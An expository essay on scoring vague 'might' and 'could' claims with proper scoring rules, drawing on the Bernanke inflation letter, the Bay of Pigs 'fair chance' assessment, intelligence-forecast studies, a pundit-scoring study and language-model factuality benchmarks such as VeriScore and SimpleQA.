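# How to score "might" and "could" claims so that vague warnings carry a cost

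## What possibility claims are and why ordinary scoring misses them

A possibility claim is a statement, made without a probability, that something might, may or could be so, or that the speaker cannot rule it out. Forecasters, intelligence analysts and language models make such claims, often as warnings. They are hard to mark right or wrong afterwards, as a well-known warning about inflation shows.

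In 2010 a group of economists, journalists and financiers wrote to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asking the central bank to give up "quantitative easing", its large-scale purchases of assets. The Manhattan Institute's *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke* warned that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". That warning gave no probability, inflation rate or date. Inflation then stayed historically low. When Bloomberg News (2014) contacted the signatories, the historian Niall Ferguson pointed to a blog post from the year before: "Note that word 'risk.' And note the absence of a date." Uneasy Money's *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke?* (2014) summarizes the signatories' replies as two claims, that they had only warned of a risk and that the risk was still there.

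Both replies are correct readings of the sentence. The signatories could have claimed foresight if prices had jumped in 2012, and when prices did not jump, they could point to the word "risk". No level of inflation in any year would have made the sentence false, so the signatories did not put their reputations at stake by issuing the warning, and a reader could not use it to tell people who warn well from people who warn about everything.

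### The "fair chance" assessment

Vague words can also do harm earlier, before anyone has decided what to do. When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the CIA had a plan to land Cuban exiles near the port of Trinidad and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, assessed the plan on February 3. The State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* gives their conclusion that it "has a fair chance of ultimate success".

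Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the assessment, expected readers to take "a fair chance" as "not too good", according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues). *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) compares the intended meaning to a grade of C and puts the Chiefs' actual estimate at roughly three in ten. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, recalled reading the phrase much as Gray meant it, but the commandant of the Marine Corps thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing papers, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. After the landing failed in April, he wondered why nobody had given a warning.

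This account is slightly simplified. Gray gave the three-in-ten figure to a historian about fifteen years later, when the failure was long known. Kennedy also received a confident telegram from a Marine colonel four days before the landing, which largely allayed his doubts, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. It would therefore be too much to blame the invasion on the words "fair chance" alone. Still, if the Chiefs had written "30%", Kennedy would have known that they thought failure more likely than success, and no reader could have taken that for an endorsement.

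The failure also didn't prove the Chiefs wrong, because they had assessed a landing at Trinidad, and in March the CIA moved it to the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles to the west. General Earle Wheeler, the director of the Joint Staff, later described hearing that the troops would fade into the swamps if the new landing went badly. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Wheeler recalled thinking that that plan had "less than a fair chance of success", so readers again have to guess what probability he meant.

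### Probability, event and date

The Chiefs' sentence goes on to say that even without immediate success, the plan "could contribute to the eventual overthrow of the Castro regime". "Could" leaves the probability unspecified, "contribute to" the event, and "eventual" the date. A warning that a cyberattack could cause serious disruption has the same three gaps.

A forecast can be specific in some ways and still be impossible to score. "A 70% chance of serious disruption this year" has a number and a date, but nobody can score it until someone has decided whether an hour of failed card payments at one bank is serious. In a Bloomberg interview also carried by ThinkAdvisor (2014), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, confidently forecast that core inflation would go above 2 percent, but said he did not know when. Core inflation is measurable, so the forecast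 could come true, but it could never be proved wrong because it had no deadline. Holtz-Eakin evidently knew this, having just said that "the clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date".

Outcome criteria close the second and third gaps. They are the written conditions and date that decide whether an event counts as having happened. The Chiefs' memorandum shows why they are needed. Its summary attaches "fair chance" to "ultimate success", but its annex attaches the same phrase to one part of the exiles' mission, holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and set off uprisings. A force could hold a beachhead for a month and still lose the war, so even with Gray's figure of three in ten, a reader can't tell which event the probability refers to.

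### "Might" and "could"

People use "might" and "could" interchangeably, but the words can mean different things. "Might" usually means that nothing the speaker knows rules out the event. "Could" often describes what a person, an army or a machine is able to do.

The Chiefs' staff made both kinds of claim. They estimated that five guerrilla bands near the landing area "may cooperate with the task force", which meant that the staff did not know. They also wrote that, without interference, the Cuban Army "could move substantial forces to the area by D+2" (two days after the landing). This second claim is about roads, vehicles and distances, so it is true or false even if the army never sets out, and a timed march would largely settle it.

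One success in such a test proves the ability, but one failure may only mean that the testers set up the trial badly. If nobody tests the ability, the claim is as hard to prove wrong as any "might". McNamara told the investigators after the landing that it had been "quite clear" the exiles could turn to guerrilla war if they had to. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, replied that this "never had a chance to be tested". The investigators found that the belief had greatly influenced the decision to go ahead.

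The word alone does not show which claim a speaker is making. For example, the "could" in "could contribute to the eventual overthrow" means "might". It is better to ask whether a test today would settle the claim or whether everyone has to wait and see. The usual tool for claims of the second kind is a scoring rule.

### Scoring a stated probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the outcome into a score. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

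The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and higher is better. The same 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. (Many statisticians, including Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, flip the sign so that lower is better here too.) The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In an example from the forecasting site Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

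Both formulas need a probability, p. If the Trinidad landing had gone ahead and failed, a forecast of 30% success would have scored 0.09 on the Brier rule, and one of 60% would have scored 0.36. "A fair chance" could not have been scored, because it gives no number for p.

Some scoring rules reward forecasters for exaggerating. Metaculus describes an obvious scoring rule in which the score is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. Under this rule, a forecaster who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, while one who says 5%, despite knowing the chance is higher, averages 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecaster does better, averaging −0.45 to the exaggerator's −0.54.

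A proper scoring rule is one under which stating one's real probability gives the best expected score, and it is strictly proper if nothing else does as well. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Brier's 1950 paper, the first attempt to find a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The log score is also strictly proper. Researchers now use both rules as rewards when training language models to forecast, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares them with three others.

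### Calibration, discrimination and the reference forecast

An average score mixes two qualities. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they put at 20% will happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. Ann gives every event a 30% chance, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Ben says 60% for 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts discriminate between more and less likely events. Ann's average Brier score is 0.21 and Ben's is 0.15, where lower is better. Carla sorts the events as Ben does but says 80% where he says 60%, and this overconfidence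 raises her score to 0.166.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) gives the general formula, in which the average score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty in the events themselves. Ben's average score is 0 − 0.06 + 0.21, and Carla's is 0.016 − 0.06 + 0.21.

Calibration alone can mislead badly. Resin re-examined a method for adjusting the probabilities that image-recognition programs attach to their labels. On one standard set of pictures, the method cut the calibration error to about a seventh. But it also more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of mislabeled pictures from about 5% to 11%, because the adjusted probabilities had lost much of their ability to distinguish one kind of picture from another.

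Ann's 0.21 is still useful as a score to beat. A reference forecast is a simple forecast, often a base rate, whose score is compared with a forecaster's. Someone who always states the base rate q gets an average Brier score of q(1 − q). This result appears in *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark on predicting how language models will score. When q is 30%, the formula gives 0.21, so Ben's 0.15 is a 29% improvement.

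The choice of reference forecast matters a good deal for rare events. Metaculus measures its Baseline score for yes-or-no questions against a flat 50%. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. If only one event in twenty happens, anyone can score well above the 50% reference by forecasting 5% every time. Beating a 5% reference takes some knowledge of which events will happen.

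### One outcome and many

A single outcome cannot refute a probability between 0 and 1. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and the journalist Dan Gardner gave an example in the Wall Street Journal (2015). A prediction market had put the chance that the Supreme Court would strike down the Obama health care law at 75%. The court upheld the law, and a prominent columnist called the forecast wrong. But the forecast left a 25% chance that the court would uphold the law, and events with that probability happen about one time in four.

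The score on a single question can be higher for the worse forecast. If someone believes an event has an 80% chance but announces 99%, they get +99 on Metaculus's scale if it occurs, compared with +68 for announcing 80%. Over many such questions, announcing 99% averages −34, while announcing 80% averages +28.

A long series of forecasts is easier to judge than a single one. If a forecaster gives 75% to each of 100 unrelated events and only 50 of them happen, the forecasts were almost certainly bad, since accurate ones would produce a result that poor less than once in ten million tries. The series can mix events as different as elections, landings and court rulings, provided each forecast included a numerical probability.

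If the speaker says "might" instead of 75%, the series no longer helps test the claims. When a speaker says a hundred things might happen and none do, the result doesn't contradict the speaker, who never said how many to expect. A reader can still count how often this speaker's warnings come true and discount the next one accordingly.

Scorers can handle possibility claims in four ways. They can leave the claims out of the score, because the scoring formula needs a probability. They can count the claims against the speaker as a failure to commit. They can score an implied probability, which is the number a reader or a fixed table assigns to the speaker's words. Or they can ask the speaker for a probability or a range of probabilities, a definite event and a date.

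## Leaving "might" and "could" claims out of the score

The simplest rule is to score only forecasts that come with a probability and drop the rest. The case for it is that a claim compatible with every outcome isn't a forecast, so any score it gets comes from the grader. For example, the signatories of the 2010 letter to Bernanke gave no probability for the "risk" of high inflation. If inflation stays low, a grader who reads "risk" as a 50% chance gives them a Brier score of 0.25, while one who reads it as 10% gives them 0.01. Nothing in the letter supports one reading over the other.

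Exclusion also puts no pressure on analysts to claim more than they know. In *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, a paper on intelligence work that the CIA later released, Zlotnick admits that words such as "possibly" and "may" invite comparison with an oracle whose prophecies cover every contingency, but replies that analysts would serve their readers poorly by overstating their knowledge. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* reports that professional forecasters argue vigorously that demands for clarity stop them from saying what they mean. Exclusion lets them keep writing as they like, but gives them no credit for "might" and "could" claims.

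### Claims that rule nothing out

The philosopher Karl Popper supplied the main argument in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), which measures a statement's content by what it rules out. "It will rain here tomorrow" rules out a dry day, so tomorrow's weather can refute it. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" rules out nothing, so someone who hears it learns nothing about the weather. "20 millimeters will fall before noon" has more content than "it will rain" because it rules out more.

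Popper also pointed out that nobody can refute a bare claim that something exists, such as "there is a white raven somewhere", because the search can always go on. Holtz-Eakin's forecast that core inflation would pass 2 percent has this form because it had no deadline. A deadline would have made it refutable. But "inflation might pass 2 percent by December" can't be refuted even with a deadline, because "might" allows for inflation staying low.

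This argument seems to apply to numerical forecasts too, since "a 70% chance of rain" doesn't rule out a dry day. Popper recognized that no series of outcomes, however long, strictly contradicts a probability, so he proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable series as if the hypothesis had ruled them out. Under that agreement, a long enough series can refute numerical forecasts but not "might" claims, because "might" doesn't imply how many events to expect.

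### What "might" does if it doesn't predict

Some philosophers of language reach a similar conclusion from the meaning of the word. Frank Veltman's *Defaults in Update Semantics* (1996) treats what a person knows as a set of possibilities, s, and the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to that set. An ordinary sentence removes the possibilities in which it is false. "Might" only runs a test:

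s[might φ] = s if φ holds in at least one possibility in s, and the empty set otherwise.

Suppose a missing ship may be in port, at sea or on the seabed. "It hasn't sunk" removes the third possibility. "It might be in port" removes nothing, and it passes the test because port is still a possibility. If a radio message then shows that the ship is at sea, repeating "it might be in port" would fail the test, but the earlier claim was still fine when the speaker made it.

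Seth Yalcin's *Epistemic Modals* (2007) argues against reading "it might be raining" as a report of the speaker's ignorance. "Suppose it is raining and I don't know it" makes sense, but "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" does not. If "might not" just described what the speaker fails to know, both sentences should be equally acceptable. On Yalcin's account, "might φ" is true relative to a body of information if that information leaves φ open as a possibility. The actual weather doesn't affect whether "it might be raining" is true in this sense. This is a serious obstacle for a grader, because the actual weather is the only new thing a grader learns by the end of the day.

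Neither account explains well why anyone would say "might". Ivano Ciardelli, Jeroen Groenendijk and Floris Roelofsen suggest in *Attention! Might in Inquisitive Semantics* (2009) that the word draws attention to a possibility without giving information about whether it is the case. Their formal version of "might p" puts p next to a trivial possibility that covers every case, so the sentence excludes nothing but still singles out p. A harbor master who had forgotten to check the port would find "the ship might be in port" useful, even if the ship turned out to be at sea.

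On this account, readers can judge a warning by whether the danger deserved attention and whether anybody had already thought of it, even if the warning is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Under Veltman's test, a warning can also be wrong when it is made. If the Joint Chiefs' staff had known in February 1961 that the guerrilla bands near Trinidad had surrendered, their statement that the bands "may cooperate" would have been wrong. An auditor could find such an error in the files without waiting for the landing.

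All this concerns the literal meaning of "might", but speakers often convey more, including some idea of how likely the event is. It also doesn't cover every use of "could". Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a briefing officer who points to a new airfield on a map and says that the terrain is such that the country's forces "could easily lengthen the runways". The officer then adds, "It is possible that they will." A surveyor can check the first claim, which would be false if there were a cliff at the end of the runway. Only the second is a possibility claim, so a grader who deletes every sentence containing "could" also removes testable claims.

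### Fifteen Canadian analysts

The best-known application of the rule is Mandel and Barnes (2014). *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* examined real intelligence reports by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. Alan Barnes had directed the analysts' division and given it a fixed vocabulary. David Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options that "very unlikely" stood for 10% and "almost certain" for 90%. The analysts recorded these numbers in internal versions of their reports, but government readers saw only the words.

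The division assigned no number to "could" and "might" because it considered them too imprecise. The researchers therefore dropped the 372 forecasts that used these words, about 16% of the unconditional ones, before scoring. Conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", had already been removed. The researchers also dropped 381 forecasts whose outcomes were unclear.

| What remained at each step | Number |
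|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Those with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Those that clearly came true or did not | 1,562 |
| Those by a single analyst, with complete data | 1,514 |

The 1,514 scored forecasts were very good. Their mean Brier score was 0.074, of which miscalibration contributed only 0.016, and 94% of them were on the right side of 50%. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.240. Senior analysts were somewhat better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. The main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on harder questions and on those more important to policy makers. When the researchers moved the forecasts to more extreme points on the division's own scale, for example from 75% to 90%, the typical gap between forecast probability and observed frequency shrank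 from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

Mandel and Barnes then asked whether the exclusions had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. They assumed that readers would probably read "could" or "might" as a 50% chance, treated such claims as forecasts of 0.5, and got a mean Brier score of 0.097. They ran a similar check on the forecasts with unclear outcomes, giving partial credit for partial occurrences, and got 0.090. They concluded that selection did not explain the good results.

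The first check's mean of 0.097 is a little puzzling. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so adding all 372 claims to the 1,514 would give a mean of about 0.109. A mean of 0.097 fits roughly 230 added claims, and Mandel and Barnes do not say how many they added. The difference hardly affects their conclusion, since both means are far below 0.240. The conclusion would hold even if the analysts had put 90% on all 372 events and been wrong every time. The overall mean would then have been about 0.22, still better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything.

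But the check can't reveal anything about the "could" claims themselves, because 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The researchers could have run it without finding out whether any of the events happened. The choice of 0.5 isn't neutral either. If one in twenty of the events happened, an analyst who had written 5% each time would have averaged about 0.05, a fifth of the score the check gives. Defenders of exclusion can fairly say that they object to this kind of invented score.

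Leaving out these claims also weakens one of the study's other arguments. Few of the scored forecasts lay between 40% and 60%, and Mandel and Barnes took this as a sign that the analysts were not being overly cautious, since cautious analysts would have given more forecasts near 50%. But a cautious analyst could write "could" instead, and the claim would be excluded from the sample. If such words do mean 50%, as the check assumes, then restoring the 372 claims would put about a fifth of all the forecasts at exactly 50%. The share on the correct side of 50% would fall from 94% to roughly three-quarters, because the added claims would be on neither side.

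The problem was larger in the follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017). Of the 3,622 forecasts collected, only 2,013 used verbal probabilities, such as "likely", that the researchers could translate into numbers. The other 1,609, or 44%, used language too imprecise to translate, which the researchers thought probably made the forecasts less useful to readers too. The translatable forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence.

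Mandel and Barnes repeated the 0.5 check, now called "cautious ignorance", and the full set still did much better than several guessing strategies. But with so many claims missing, the result depends heavily on this assumption. The 1,609 entries at 0.5 would alone add 0.111 to the mean Brier score, more than the whole average in the first study. The researchers also tested whether easy topics explained the good scores, and found that the reports' key judgments did as well as the rest. That is reassuring about the forecasts they could code, but the analysts may still have turned to vague language when a question was hard.

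### Hedged sentences in automated fact-checking

Developers who measure the accuracy of language models face the same choice. In a common method, a program splits a model's answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, and reports how many the evidence supports. Two early versions, FActScore and SAFE, tried to check everything. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that this unfairly penalizes models for examples and hypotheticals that no search could confirm. Their program, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state.

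VeriScore's instructions exclude opinions, advice and hypotheticals, and give "would be" and the subjunctive as signs of a hypothetical. They don't mention "might" or "could", but one of the worked examples contains a "might". It quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back", then adds that with another team, NBA history might have been different. The program should extract the fact that Garnett said the quoted words and ignore the speculation.

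Claimify, a program from Microsoft Research, excludes speculative claims more explicitly. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) lists "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" among the sentences with nothing to verify. In the paper's tests, Claimify dropped a sentence predicting that a treatment "could revolutionize transplantation", and the language model's stated reasons included the word "could". When only part of a sentence is speculative, Claimify cuts that part. One sentence described organisms that are threatened by logging and mining and "may not survive much longer". Claimify kept the threats and removed the forecast. It also kept a statement that an explosion "can spin the neutron star" to 600 rotations per second, which is a claim about what explosions are able to do, like the officer's remark about the runways.

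Claimify's instructions treat speculation differently when it is attributed to someone. For example, they leave intact a sentence saying that some economists anticipate a doubling of production costs. The checker will then look for economists who anticipated it, and if it finds them, it will count the sentence as correct even if costs don't double. So a model earns no credit for saying that a technology could help fight climate change, but can earn credit for saying that people discuss its potential to do so.

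Deciding which sentences belong in the score is difficult. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people label 6,490 sentences from a Microsoft chatbot's answers. In the first practice round their agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements. They found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences. Of those sentences, the extraction tool VeriScore found a claim in only about two-thirds, while another tool, Claimify, found one in 94%. Human checkers can also disagree about modal verbs. In an example from Song and colleagues, the claim was that parents "can" choose a child's eye color, and the evidence was that in theory they "could". Two annotators accepted this as support and the third did not.

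VeriScore has one feature that the Canadian studies lack: answers with too few checkable claims lose points. The score combines precision P, the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports, with recall R, the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose K is 20 and an answer makes 20 claims, of which 16 have support. Precision, recall and the score are all 0.8. If the model hedges the four unsupported claims and the program drops them, precision rises to 1 and the score to 0.89. If the model also hedges half of the supported claims, recall falls to 0.4 and the score to 0.57. Hedging therefore raises the score when the model hedges only its weak claims, and lowers it when the model hedges everything.

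The target, K, is the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers on that kind of task, so if every model hedged more, both the target and the penalty would fall. The target also lowers the scores of brief answers. On one set of short questions, GPT-4o had a slightly larger share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku but scored lower, because it made about three claims per answer and Haiku made five or six. Researchers still use VeriScore despite these drawbacks. *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main metric.

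### Choosing what to be judged on

Leaving "might" and "could" claims out of the score lets speakers choose which of their claims are scored. An analyst can improve their average score by giving numbers on easy questions and writing "could" about harder ones, such as wars and coups. No one has shown that the Canadian analysts did this deliberately, and they had little reason to, since their numbers were for internal use. But even when they gave numbers, they were more cautious on harder and more important questions, and the same caution probably led them to write "could" at times.

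A defender of exclusion can reply that the grader should publish the excluded share next to the score. "0.074, with 16% of forecasts left out for vague wording" is less misleading than "0.074". If two offices have the same Brier score but one leaves out 16% of its forecasts and the other 44%, a reader has good reason to prefer the first. The grader doesn't invent a probability for anyone, and vagueness still counts against speakers because everyone can see how often they declined to commit themselves. Song and colleagues publish a similar figure, the number of verifiable claims per sentence, which ranged from 2.31 in continuations of nonfiction books to 0.03 in short stories.

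The reported share of forecasts left out of the score should cover every reason for leaving them out. In the first Canadian study, 16% were left out for missing probabilities, but only 1,514 of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts reached the final score, so the total left out was 35%. A single percentage also doesn't show whether an analyst hedges about trivial questions or about serious ones such as invasions. Mandel and Barnes had experts rate the difficulty and importance of the forecasts they scored. If graders did the same for the forecasts they leave out, readers could see whether the vague claims cluster on the most important questions.

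Even a detailed breakdown is useful only for speakers who have made several forecasts. The signatories of the Bernanke letter would get no score and an excluded share of 100%, but that share is based on one warning, and a careful forecaster might also write one vague letter. The excluded share also discourages vague warnings only if readers look at it, and an editor or a minister may look only at the average score.

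## Counting uncommitted claims against the speaker

A grader who doubts that anyone will look at the share of excluded claims can include the vague claims in the average instead. Suppose a correct prediction earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and a columnist writes that a senator might lose in November. The grader can give this claim zero points but still count it among the columnist's predictions. The grader can also ignore the "might" and score the claim as "the senator will lose". Or the grader can mark the claim wrong even if the senator does lose.

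The case for all three rules is that the columnist could have been clearer, by writing "will probably lose" or "30%". By writing "might", the columnist kept the chance to claim foresight later, and it seems fair to penalize that. The rules are also simple, because the grader doesn't have to invent a probability for "might". A speaker who knows the rule beforehand can avoid the penalty by making a definite prediction.

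### Zero points for a hedge

In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and three other Hamilton College students gave hedges zero points when they scored 26 American pundits and politicians. They searched newspaper columns and transcripts of Sunday talk shows from September 2007 to December 2008 for predictions. Using a dictionary of predictive phrases, they rated each prediction from 1 (it cannot happen) to 5 (it will happen), with 3 for a hedge. When they found a new phrase, each student rated it and they used the average. Two students coded each person separately, then agreed on a final list that left out untestable predictions.

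A prediction that leaned the right way earned +1, one that leaned the wrong way earned −1, and a hedge earned 0. The students divided the total by the number of predictions, hedges included, and multiplied by ten, so scores could run from −10 to 10. Paul Krugman, the economist and New York Times columnist, made 15 correct predictions, 1 wrong one and 1 hedged one:

10 × (15 − 1) / 17 = 8.2.

Krugman would have scored 8.8 if the hedge had been left out of the total. The students' counts make it easy to work out how the same people would have scored under other rules.

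| | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Score if hedges are left out | Score if hedges earn zero (the students' rule) | Score if hedges are marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Ed Rendell | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Chuck Schumer | 11 | 2 | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Kathleen Parker | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

Krugman and Rendell, then governor of Pennsylvania, were right and wrong equally often, so they tie if hedges are left out. Under the students' rule, Rendell scores lower because he hedged more. Parker, a columnist, was never wrong and would have a perfect score if hedges were left out. Under the students' rule, Parker falls just below Schumer, a senator who was wrong twice but never hedged. Six predictions are too few to rank anybody, but the example shows how much the treatment of two sentences can change a ranking.

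Scoring a hedge as zero doesn't always count against the speaker, because it pulls the average toward zero from either side. A pundit with two correct predictions and six wrong ones averages −5, and adding eight hedges raises that to −2.5. So the rule penalizes vagueness in people who are usually right and rewards it in people who are usually wrong, which is close to the opposite of what a reader would want.

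Daniel (2011) responded to the study the day after it came out, in a post on the blog Crooked Timber titled *Scoring the pundits*. He praised the students for auditing pundits at all but objected that they weighted every prediction equally. A card counter at blackjack loses more hands than they win but still makes money by betting heavily when the odds are good. Pundits, similarly, are more confident in some predictions than in others. The students recorded this confidence on their word scale but scored only the direction of each prediction, so a cautious 4 counted the same as a flat 5. They had foreseen this objection and thought the direction was accurate enough. Daniel guessed that weighting by confidence would spread the scores out without necessarily changing their order. But he thought the most dangerous pundit was "the guy who says he's more certain than he really is", and nobody can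 identify that person from a score that treats 4 and 5 alike.

A correct prediction also earns the same point however hard it was to make. A commenter on the post pointed out that someone who had predicted in 2002 that Osama bin Laden would be killed within nine years would score the same as someone who had correctly named the year, the country and the killers. Donaldson and colleagues conceded that many of their best scorers had made obvious predictions. The columnist David Brooks, for example, got a point for saying after the financial crisis that "oversight will be put in place". A pundit can therefore avoid the penalty for hedging by making safe predictions firmly, which is of little use to readers.

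The ranking is weak evidence about anyone's skill. The period included only one presidential election, which the Democrats won, and politicians rarely predict their own party's defeat. The students noted that being on the winning side helped Schumer's score a good deal.

### Ignoring the hedge

Tests of language models more often ignore the hedge. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with one indisputable answer. A ChatGPT model grades every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). The questions are about settled facts, not the future, but the answers are hedged with the same words.

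Under the grader's instructions, "hedging and guessing are permissible" if the answer contains the right information and no errors, but a wrong statement is still wrong when it comes with words like "it is possible that". In one sample question, about the names of Barack Obama's children, a model that answers "Malia and Sasha" but adds that it isn't sure gets full credit. An answer that it may be the case that Obama's child is named James is marked wrong, just as it would be without the hedge. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

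This stops a model from escaping blame for a wrong answer by adding "possibly", but it also discards any information in the hedge. If two models give identical answers, except that one says "I'm not sure" whenever it is wrong and never when it is right, both get the same score. The one that hedges is far more useful, because its users know which answers to check. The rule can also be too generous. Under it, the signatories of the 2010 letter to Bernanke would have been wrong about inflation, which many readers would think fair. But if prices had jumped, they would have earned full credit for a firm forecast they never made.

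Ignoring the hedge is the right choice for some purposes. A researcher who wants to know whether a model sounds confident when it is right must first check whether its answer was right. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reuses SimpleQA's wording on hedges with GPT-5-mini as the grader, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its grader to ignore "linguistic cues" and to grade even random guesses. Ignoring the hedge becomes a problem when this grade is the final score.

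Graders also need a rule for answers that offer several candidates. The 2024 instructions counted "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia" as incorrect. For *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the automatic grader mark each answer ten times. They then read the answers whose grades varied most, which included soft refusals and hedges. Their new instructions count an answer as not attempted unless it eventually settles on one candidate, so that a model gains nothing by listing guesses. *Cortex* (2026) puts uncertain answers in general under "not attempted", along with answers too vague to make a factual claim. So "it may be James" is incorrect on one version of the test and could count as not attempted on another.

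### What a non-answer costs

The difference matters because SimpleQA's main score treats non-answers more gently than errors. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted, the score is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

In the F-score, a non-answer earns nothing but stays in the total, like a hedge in the Hamilton study. It adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer does, which still lowers the score a lot. In the results of Haas and colleagues, two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, have almost the same F-score, 28.3% and 28.2%. Claude answered 19% of the questions correctly and 16% incorrectly, and didn't attempt the rest. Gemini answered 28% correctly and 69% incorrectly. Rating these models as equal will seem strange to anyone who would rather hear "I don't know" than a falsehood. On the Hamilton scale, Claude would get 0.3 and Gemini −4.1.

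The F-score usually encourages a model to guess even when it is much less than 50% sure, which is the threshold Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Let c be the number of correct answers and D the denominator of the F-score before one more question arrives. Skipping the question gives a score of 2c/(D + 1), and guessing with a chance q of being right gives an expected score of (2c + 2q)/(D + 2). Guessing is better when q is greater than c/(D + 1), which on a long test is about half the current F-score. A model that scores 28% therefore gains on average from any guess with more than a 14% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers, which would let the grader choose the threshold.

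*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later set of tests from Google, reports several of these measures side by side, including a "hedging rate", the percentage of questions a model did not attempt. It notes that guessing is the best strategy if the score is plain accuracy, while accuracy on attempted questions rewards hedging. On questions that models had to answer from memory, OpenAI's o3 was right 57.0% of the time and its GPT-5 55.7%. But GPT-5 left 13.3% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 1.9%, and on the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 led by 64.3% to 58.2%. GPT-5 also had the higher F-score. The leaderboard's overall ranking uses plain accuracy, so an unanswered question counts the same as a wrong answer.

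### Marking every hedge wrong

The Hamilton students gave hedges zero points in their ranking but counted them as failures in their statistical test. The test checked whether a pundit did better than a coin flip by comparing the number of correct predictions with all predictions, including hedges. Eugene Robinson, a Washington Post columnist, had 7 right, 1 wrong and 3 hedged. A coin gets at least 7 out of 11 right about 27% of the time, so Robinson's record looks unremarkable. (The students give 16% because they calculated the chance of exactly 7.) Without the hedges, his record is 7 out of 8, which a coin matches or beads only 3.5% of the time, so by the usual standard he did better than chance. The second comparison is fairer because a coin never hedges, but it leaves out the three questions on which Robinson didn't commit.

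A more recent benchmark, ABISS, shows how much this choice can reorder a ranking. It tests language models that turn ordinary questions into database queries, and many of its questions are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a user asks for students' email addresses when the database holds both a personal and a university address for each student. The model can ask which one the user means, or it can write a query that returns both. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) calls the second response a hedge. It is closer to predicting that one of two candidates will win, and is not a "might" claim.

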